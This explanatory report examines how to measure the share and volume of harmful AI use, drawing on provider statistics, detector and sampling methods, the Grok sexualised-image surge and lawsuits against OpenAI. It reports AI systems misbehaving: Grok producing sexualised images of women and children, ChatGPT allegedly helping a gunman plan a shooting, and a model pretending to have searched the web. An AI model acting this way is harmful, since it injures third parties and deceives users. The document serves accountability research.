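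A detector that misses most of the harm causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI model that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in them. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true share from zero flags. A provider that reports finding almost no fraud has therefore shown very little unless it also shows how much fraud its detector misses.

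The correction can't be calculated when a detector flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate, because the formula's denominator is then zero. It also gives wrong answers if the detector's accuracy has changed since it was tested. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers can reuse one measurement of an AI judge's accuracy for several models only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them. A regulator who tested a fraud detector on B's traffic couldn't assume that it works equally well on A's, where the fraudsters may write differently.

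### How many requests to check

B could avoid relying on the detector by having reviewers label a random sample. The number of requests they need depends mainly on how many harmful ones they expect to find. For a 95% chance of coming within a fifth of the true share, the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × (1 − share) / (0.2² × share)

At a share of 0.01%, the sample would need about 960,000 requests, of which about 96 would be harmful. Labelling the whole sample at 30 seconds per request would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. A, whose share is 30%, would need only 224 requests.

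Showing that harmful use is extremely rare takes an even larger sample. If reviewers find nothing harmful in n random requests, they can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3/n. To show that the share is below one in a million, they would therefore need to check three million requests and find nothing harmful. Even then, B might be serving almost 1,000 harmful requests a month.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 960,000 will contain about 960 false alarms, ten times the number of real cases. Correcting these takes fairly little work, because a second, more careful reviewer only has to check the thousand or so requests that the first reviewers marked. Experts may still disagree about the harder cases. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another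 only 71% to 77% of the time.

B can greatly reduce the labelling by using its detector to choose which requests to review. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 of the 1.09 million flagged requests and find 826 harmful. That implies between 84,000 and 96,000 harmful requests among all those flagged. They also label 300,000 of the unflagged requests and find three harmful, which implies between 2,000 and 29,000 among all those unflagged. Adding the two ranges gives a total of 86,000 to 125,000. This range is about as narrow as the one from 960,000 random requests, but requires only about a third of the labelling.

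B doesn't need to know the detector's sensitivity or specificity, because reviewers check both flagged and unflagged requests. If the detector gets worse, the range becomes wider but remains correct. Reviewers spend most of their effort on the unflagged requests, where each harmful request they find represents about 3,300 others. A provider that reviews only flagged requests avoids this work but learns nothing about the harmful requests its detector misses.

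*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined version that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, runs every day. Pinterest gives each item a chance of selection based on its number of viewers and a detector's risk score, instead of sorting content into two groups. To correct for these unequal chances, it weights each selected item by one divided by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. For three kinds of banned content, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

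An AI model does most of Pinterest's labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human reviewers. Pinterest tests the model against experts' labels before using it and has people review some of each day's items as a check. Dobi and colleagues also found that the share of views that went to violating content was only weakly related to the number of violations users reported. Counting complaints would probably work even worse for a chatbot, since a fraudster has no reason to report his own conversation and his victim may never know that he used a chatbot.

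### How platforms measure prevalence

Meta has for years published prevalence figures, defined as a share of views. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post that a million people see is a million times as likely to be sampled as one that a single person sees, because it has exposed more people to harm.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% at the end of 2025. Violent and graphic content rose to between 0.20% and 0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Meta also says that about 91% of its enforcement decisions on Facebook were correct, but this figure doesn't measure how much violating content Meta misses.

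A published share can change without any change in what people see. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says prevalence only "appeared to increase" because the company had retrained its reviewers, who then labelled the samples differently. If retraining can raise a share by about half, more lenient instructions could lower it by as much. A regulator would need access to the labelled samples to tell a change in labelling from a change in content.

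YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reports a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier. The rate excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. It also rises when YouTube bans more kinds of content. Stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

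Google paid a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the method. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) explains that YouTube sorts videos into five groups by risk score, including one for videos without a score, and samples thousands of views a day. It samples the riskier groups out of proportion to their size and adjusts the numbers daily. For the first quarter of 2021, the estimated violative view rate was 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. Barnett called the method statistically sound, but he had no access to the underlying data and didn't evaluate the reviewers' accuracy. The margin covers only sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if reviewers consistently missed one kind of violation.

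Some harms are too rare even for this method. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook handled violations that make up between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 items. Facebook could get only about 1,000 labels a day for each policy, so on many days reviewers found no violations. Facebook therefore reported an upper bound that the true share has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding.

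An upper bound is useful for regulation because checking fewer items raises it, so a company that must keep its bound under a limit has a reason to check more.

Critics object that prevalence hides how much harm there is. Facebook cut its removals of hate speech by 79%, yet its prevalence figure barely changed. *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, by the advocacy group Online Hate Prevention Institute, argues that either almost nobody would have seen the posts Facebook used to remove, or the figure doesn't reflect what users see. The first explanation is quite possible, because posts that nobody sees don't affect a share of views. The group's chief executive compares Meta's approach to measuring Mount Everest in light-years. The comparison fairly criticizes reporting a share without the total, but it doesn't show that the share is wrong.

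### Studying private conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages in private, whereas posts on a social network are often public. An AI provider that wants to learn how people use its model has to do so without letting its staff read all of these conversations.

Anthropic's tool for estimating this share is Clio, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes. An AI model first summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries and describes each group. It drops groups with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50. Finally, another model scores each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

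Clio can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to build a detector for, such as several hundred conversations in which users ask for reviews of the same shop. It is less useful for measuring rare harm. If 40 people each have one conversation asking for help with poisons, and a group needs at least 50 conversations to appear in the results, theirs will be left out. Lowering the minimum would reveal the group but also make individuals easier to identify. Clio also groups conversations by what users appear to want, so a fraudster who poses convincingly as a bank employee will be grouped with real bank employees.

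The privacy protection isn't perfect either. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's original paper, warns that personal details could get through if several stages fail in the same way, and that group descriptions might reveal sensitive facts about a community. *CLIOPATRA* studies how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's results.

OpenAI has used a different method. It automatically removes identifying information from conversations, has an AI model grade the replies, and publishes only the overall rates. This method suits measuring known kinds of harm, because every sampled conversation counts even if no other resembles it.

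### What AI providers have published

OpenAI used that method to produce some of the most detailed rates from any AI provider. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four OpenAI models gave replies that broke the company's rules. Two categories of these replies are close to misuse because they cover going along with requests about crime.

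| Model and period | Non-violent crime, per 100,000 replies | Violent crime, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August–November 2025 | 31.0 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.1, November–December 2025 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025–January 2026 | 13.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 11.4 | 15.9 |

The latest rate for non-violent crime is 0.0114%, very close to the 0.01% invented for Provider B. Banned sexual content was almost ten times as common, at 0.1102% of replies, so counting all rule-breaking would make the model seem to assist far more crime.

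These are rates of harmful replies, not of attempts, so they can't show the safeguard failure rate.

The rates for GPT-5.4 come from about 700,000 conversations, so a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 represents roughly 80 replies. Chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction. Mistakes by the AI grader could matter more. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors would account for 10 of the 11.4 flagged replies per 100,000. OpenAI had tested its graders but did not correct the published rates for their errors.

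The fall since GPT-5 is better evidence than any single rate. If the grader makes false alarms at the same rate for every model, false alarms account for at most 11.4 per 100,000 in any row, so most of GPT-5's 31.0 must be real. But if ChatGPT's total number of replies had grown 2.7 times, it would have given as many harmful replies as before. Rates also often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, so a regulator shouldn't rely heavily on one month's figure.

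Williams and colleagues mainly wanted to predict such rates before a model's release. They took real conversations with an older model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. For non-violent crime, they predicted a rate of 12.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 11.4. For a form of deception in which the model pretends to have searched the web, their prediction was 21 times too low. Across all 20 categories, their predictions were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they were better where rates had changed substantially.

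Outsiders could use the same method with public data. The researchers tried it on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. An auditor could therefore get a rough idea of a model's behaviour without the provider's records. But someone planning a fraud is unlikely to volunteer the conversation for research, so a public collection may underrepresent serious misuse. Where a model's output is public, outsiders can count harmful results directly, as researchers have done with images from xAI's chatbot Grok.

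Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The company doesn't give the total number of accounts alongside this figure, so readers can't use it to calculate the share that was banned. The figure also doesn't measure the volume of misuse, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from unsupported countries, and one person can open many accounts. A rise in bans could result from more misuse, better detection or stricter rules.

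Banned users made 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 cases, or about 11% of them. Those reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but the share of bans that were mistaken is unknown because most banned users never appealed. Some were probably criminals who opened another account, and others may have been honest customers who didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble.

The best-known rate from an AI provider concerns possible suicidal intent, not misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (ABC7 News, 2025) put the number at 1.2 million people a week. These people may need help, but they aren't using the model to hurt others or break the law, so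 a count of harmful use should exclude them.

The figure still shows how a small share of a large user base can be many people. A company can accurately report either that 99.85% of its users show no such signs or that more than a million do. A small error in the share also becomes a large error in the number of people. If the true share were 0.10% rather than 0.15%, the estimate would be too high by 400,000 people. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the results significantly.

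### What a provider can't see

Every such estimate covers only the conversations the provider can examine. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, users of Temporary Chat, people who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. They also left out software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, which someone automating thousands of scam messages would probably use.

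Such gaps can contain more harmful requests than all the traffic the provider can examine. Suppose B can examine 700 million of its billion requests and finds that 0.005% of them are harmful, or 35,000. If the other 300 million have the same share, B's total is 50,000. But criminals may prefer channels that nobody monitors. If the share there is ten times as high, those channels contain 150,000 harmful requests, and B's total is 185,000. Sampling more of the 700 million would not show which total is correct.

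Some business customers insist that the provider delete their data immediately, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. B could run a detector on their requests as they arrive and keep only the number of flags, but reviewers couldn't check those flags later. Alternatively, the customer could keep the records, label a sample itself and let an outside auditor inspect the work.

A criminal can also divide a job so that no part of it looks harmful. He might use one account to ask for a list of a company's suppliers, a second for an invoice template, and a third for a polite email about new bank details. A reviewer who sees each request separately could reasonably mark all three harmless. B might connect the accounts through a shared payment card or internet address, but only by collecting more information about all its users. If the criminal sends each request to a different AI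 company, none of them could connect the requests unless they shared customer data.

Data on use is most incomplete for open-weight models. A developer may know how many times people have downloaded its model, but one copy might sit unused while another is used to write a million scam emails a day. Companies that host these models for customers may have records from which they could estimate the share of harmful use on their own services. Nobody has records of all the use on private machines, so neither the developer nor a regulator can calculate the share of harmful use across all copies of the model.

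## Counting harmful uses and weighing the harm

There are three ways to estimate the volume of harmful use:

1. Multiply the estimated share of harmful use by total use.
2. Count the cases that someone has detected, and treat the result as a minimum.
3. Count harms in the world, such as frauds and break-ins, and trace them back to the model that helped cause them.

Multiplying the share of harmful use by total use carries over any error in either figure, as it did in Mexico's estimate of smuggled guns. The result is also wrong if the share and the total are in different units. Suppose a provider finds that 0.01% of its conversations are harmful. It serves a billion requests a month, at five per conversation, so it has 200 million conversations, of which 20,000 are harmful. If it multiplied 0.01% by the billion requests, it would get 100,000.

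A count of detected cases is a minimum for the true number only if the detections are correct and nobody has counted the same case twice. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts. If a fifth of the bans are mistakes and the average offender had four accounts, the provider has caught 2,000 offenders.

Tracing harms to a model requires evidence that victims seldom have. Someone who loses money to a scam email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone which model. Many victims never report the crime, and the harm may appear months after the use that caused it.

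### Estimating the cases nobody found

Comparing two incomplete counts can give an estimate of how many cases are in neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose a provider's investigators find 400 cases of fraud in a month. Outside researchers find 150, of which 60 are also on the provider's list. The provider has therefore found 40% of the outsiders' cases. If it also found 40% of all cases, there were 1,000:

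total = provider's cases × outsiders' cases / cases in both = 400 × 150 / 60 = 1,000

The two lists contain 490 different cases, so about 510 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from about 820 to 1,170.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so a case the outsiders found is no more likely than any other to be on the provider's list. But clumsy fraudsters are easy for both the outsiders and the provider to find. Suppose the true number of cases is 2,500, of which 500 are easy to find and 2,000 are hard.

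| | Cases | Found by provider | Found by outsiders | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 320 | 90 | 58 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 80 | 60 | 2 |
| All | 2,500 | 400 | 150 | 60 |

The totals in the bottom row are the same as before, so the formula still gives 1,000, which is less than half the true number. The easy cases make the overlap too large, which makes the provider's search look more complete than it was.

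The estimate is too high if the two parties look in different places. A provider might search conversations in English while the outsiders collect scam messages in Spanish. If the provider bans fraudsters before they send anything, the outsiders also have nothing to find. The estimate is also too high if the parties fail to recognise the same case on both lists. If they matched only 50 of the 60 shared cases, the estimate would rise to 1,200. They are likely to miss matches when one list contains accounts and the other contains victims.

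### Grok's images in January 2026

In January 2026 outsiders could measure both the share and the volume of an AI model's harmful output, because the output was public. The company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has an account. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result. In late December 2025, many people began asking it to edit photos to undress women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

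Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to count the images Grok's account posted. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

New York Times reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model detected women and the other detected sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. The reporters conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

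The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children (0.5%), which implies about 23,000 in total.

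Sampling error can't explain the gap between 41% and 65%, because it is only about 30,000 either way in the CCDH's estimate of three million. The CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and it classed any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. So roughly 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the newspaper's 41%.

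The figure for children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but the CCDH's number is a central estimate, not a minimum. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, a higher share that includes images that weren't sexualised.

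None of these studies counted exactly the images that harmed someone. The CCDH didn't look at the original photographs or determine whether the people in them had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Musk's picture of himself would presumably count as sexualised under the CCDH's definition. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied users' requests and found that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*. That is a share of requests, so multiplying it by the number of images would be wrong.

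The 65% is also a share of the images that one account posted, not of everything people did with Grok. If the account had also posted 50 million text replies in the same period, sexualised images would have made up about 5% of its posts, though there would still have been three million of them.

One service can have a higher share of harmful use than another but a lower volume. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Presumably close to 100% of its use was harmful, a share well above Grok's. But in nine days Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualised images of women as the forum had videos.

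On 8 January X stopped letting non-paying users create images through the account, and the number of images fell sharply. X later said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates that restriction to 14 January and notes that Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed people. Outsiders couldn't count the images the app produced because they were private.

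Even public posts can be hard to study without a company's cooperation. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the network. Musk also sued the CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Malaysia and other countries banned Grok, and some lifted their bans after the company added safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). In mid-January, Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described the American government's intervention as limited.

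Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). That maximum depends on the size of the company, not on how many images Grok made. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it gave an update on its investigation (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission is also investigating, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of the ones it already had.

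### What the published counts measure

Most conversations with AI models are private, so the public has to rely on counts that providers publish. Those counts depend on how well a provider looks:

detected cases = volume × proportion detected

Suppose harmful use falls from 10,000 cases to 8,000, while the developer goes from detecting 10% of cases to detecting 50%. The published count would rise from 1,000 to 4,000, even though misuse fell by a fifth.

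Anthropic's account bans are hard to interpret for this reason.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

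Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the proportion of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Mistaken bans may therefore account for some of the increase, unless Anthropic became more willing to grant appeals.

American law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports, a figure that isn't quite comparable because it counts reports rather than pieces of content. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. A company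 that adds or improves such a classifier will report more even if its users upload the same amount. Anthropic's systems look for material that users upload, so these reports don't measure what its model produces.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, covering 126,226 pieces of content. This is more than eight times Anthropic's number, but neither company publishes its total use, so their shares can't be compared. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one piece of content. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, an article about an earlier rise, notes that reports can also increase because a platform changes its automated moderation or its criteria for reporting.

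NCMEC's national totals have the same problem. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million for 2025, but Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million of those after finding suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, and its reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Without them, the increase from 2024 to 2025 is about sixfold instead of 22-fold. In more than 182,000 of the remaining reports, offenders had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

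A change in the law can also raise a count. Reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC rose 323% in 2025, after a 2024 act required companies to report it. NCMEC thinks the new figure gives a more realistic picture of these crimes.

### Weighing grave and petty harms

Some providers also publish the number of organised campaigns they have stopped. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of banned accounts that were probably Chinese. In October, the company reported banning the accounts behind two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The count was two both times, but OpenAI considered the Russian operation far more serious than the usual case.

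Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by their impact, and that few score above 2. A Russian operation scored 5. It ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and it released a fake recording about an imminent water shut-off in La Paz, which the Bolivian government had to deny. An Iranian one scored 4. It invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

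These ratings put operations in order, but nobody can sensibly add them up. An operation with a score of 5 isn't necessarily five times as bad as one with a score of 1. To compare total harm, a regulator needs severity weights, which express how many times worse one kind of use is than another:

weighted volume = (petty uses × petty weight) + (grave uses × grave weight)

A million petty uses that each do $100 of harm do $100 million in total, a hundredth of the damage from one $10 billion cyberattack. A few grave uses are enough to make Provider A the more harmful of the two invented providers, even though it has fewer harmful requests. Suppose ten of A's 15,000 harmful requests each do $1 million of harm, and every other harmful request to either company does $10. A then causes about $10 million of harm and B causes $1 million.

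Money is a reasonable basis for weighting fraud but a poor one for weighting a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl. A legislature could instead weight harms by criminal sentences, so that a crime that usually brings ten years in prison would count 120 times as much as one that brings a month. But sentences also reflect the offender's record and intentions, which have little to do with how much the victim suffered.

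Whether liability depends on share or volume, giving every case the same weight can mean that the worst crimes barely affect the total. In 2025 NCMEC received just over 3,000 reports about groups and individuals who push children to hurt themselves and others, about 0.014% of its 21.3 million reports. If each of these counted as much as 1,000 ordinary reports, they would make up about 12% of the weighted total.

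Large weights also magnify mistakes. If one catastrophic use counts as much as a million scam messages, mistaking a harmless use for a catastrophic one adds that much to the total. People should therefore investigate each of the gravest cases rather than estimate their number from a sample.

Weighting the counted harms by severity can't account for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but in almost every year the count of such disasters will be zero. A regulator would have to judge the danger from other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail. Some recent AI statutes treat catastrophic harm as a separate category.

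### Harm that would have happened anyway

OpenAI's score of 5 describes the Russian operation's impact, not ChatGPT's contribution to it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. They did use it for some fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Much of the campaign might have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

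The harm that a model adds is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

added harm = harm with the model − harm without the model

Suppose a fraudster cheats two people a day when he writes his own messages and ten when he uses B's model. The model adds eight victims a day. But if he could have cheated nine with a rival's model, B's model adds only one. Both answers are correct, because "without the model" can mean without any AI or without this provider's model. The second meaning is risky as a legal test because every provider could point to its rivals. B, for example, could do so to avoid buying its detector.

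The evidence of added harm is unusually good for Grok, because the reporters counted its images before and after the surge. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the next nine days brought at least 1.5 million more. Without Grok, some users might have used one of the many existing tools for undressing people in photographs. But the CCDH's chief executive told Conger and colleagues that none of those tools was as easy to use or had as large an audience.

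Kamachee and colleagues compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered requests and results, and suspended suspicious users. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone successfully used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model with a filter that users could easily turn off, and versions of it became effective tools for making such images. The comparison suggests that a developer's decisions affect how much harm occurs. But it can't show how much harm Stable Diffusion added, because another company might soon have released something similar.

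Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a less clear case in November 2026, when it reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency said that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. A provider could cite this as evidence that the attacks would have happened anyway. But the agency also said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and attackers with no new capability can still do more harm if they can attack more targets.

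### Which provider's model was it?

The same account shows how hard it can be to attribute an attack to a provider. The attackers use programs that security professionals built to test their own defences. These programs direct AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. The NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to such programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a provider's model, and resellers sell that access.

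A victim may recognise the program by how it searches the network, but that doesn't identify the model behind it. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no record of the attack, and when someone resells access to a model, the provider may see only the reseller's account. If a reseller serves 500 criminals through 20 accounts and the provider bans those accounts, the provider's published count rises by 20, or one for every 25 criminals.

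The NCSC adds that these programs are noisy and easy to detect. Victims may therefore notice a larger proportion of AI attacks than of attacks by patient human hackers, so AI's share of detected attacks could be higher than its share of all attacks.

Criminals also combine models from different companies. A Russian operation that used ChatGPT also made videos with other companies' AI tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). Suppose criminals carry out 900 attacks: 300 with B's model alone, 300 with B's model and an open-weight model, and 300 with the open-weight model alone. B's volume is 600 if the joint attacks count in full, 450 if each counts as half, and 300 if they don't count. Counting the joint attacks in full for both developers would also bring the total to 1,200, though only 900 attacks took place.

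Even when investigators can identify the model, its share of all known harm partly reflects its popularity, as Direct Sales' share of convicted doctors did. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a website where people share AI models and videos, for material made with popular open-weight video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the explicit videos they found and 91% of the others, so it was hardly more common among explicit videos. On Reddit, it accounted for 40% of search results in forums for explicit material and only 16% in ordinary ones, which is better evidence that people particularly favour it for making such material. The researchers had no direct count of videos made without the subject's consent, so they counted explicit material in general, some of which is lawful.

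## Placing AI providers under the law of 2026

Investigators often can't tell which AI model a criminal used. Most of the suits now before the courts come from cases where the model is known because a record of the user's conversations survives. By June 2026 people had filed more than 20 suits against OpenAI over harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Some concern users who killed themselves, which isn't misuse, so the suits about violence against other people are a better guide to how courts will treat misuse.

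### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued chief executive Sam Altman personally. The suit has four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water or safe streets.

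*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children while OpenAI advertised it as safe. It also alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13.

The complaint cites a study by broadcasters in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. This figure supports the claim that OpenAI oversold its product, but it doesn't measure how many people use ChatGPT to do harm.

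The share of harmful use could matter to the deception claims. OpenAI could more easily defend calling ChatGPT safe if one conversation in ten million contributed to violence than if one in a thousand did. But a low share would not excuse a specific false promise, such as one about what the parental controls block.

Florida's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. The penalty would then depend on how many people used ChatGPT, no matter how few of them did any harm.

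Volume is most relevant to the nuisance claim, because a nuisance has to affect the public and not just one victim. But in 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, including its nuisance claim, as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts. The state could answer that gun makers lose control of their guns after selling them, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT and can change it at any time.

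The courts have not yet tested these arguments. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Later that month the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without "third-party guardrails" and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would apply regardless of the share or volume of harmful use.

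### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a student, Phoenix Ikner, allegedly killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that he uploaded photographs of his guns and ChatGPT identified them. She also alleges that it explained how to load the shotgun and turn off its safety, and told him that the Glock pistol had no safety. The shotgun didn't fire, so he used the Glock. According to Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026), state authorities have also disclosed that ChatGPT gave him information about the time and place that would produce the most victims.

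Joshi argues that anyone who read the conversations together would have realised that he was planning an attack. She says that either ChatGPT failed to connect them or OpenAI never designed it to. She also faults OpenAI for having no system that would have alerted a person to call the police.

Florida law gives some support to OpenAI's defence that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. In 1991 a Florida appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the victim of a violent patient, partly because violence is hard to predict. If a doctor who knows the patient has no such duty, a company with hundreds of millions of users can argue that it shouldn't have one either. Florida has since required some mental health professionals to report specific threats to the police, but that law doesn't cover chatbots.

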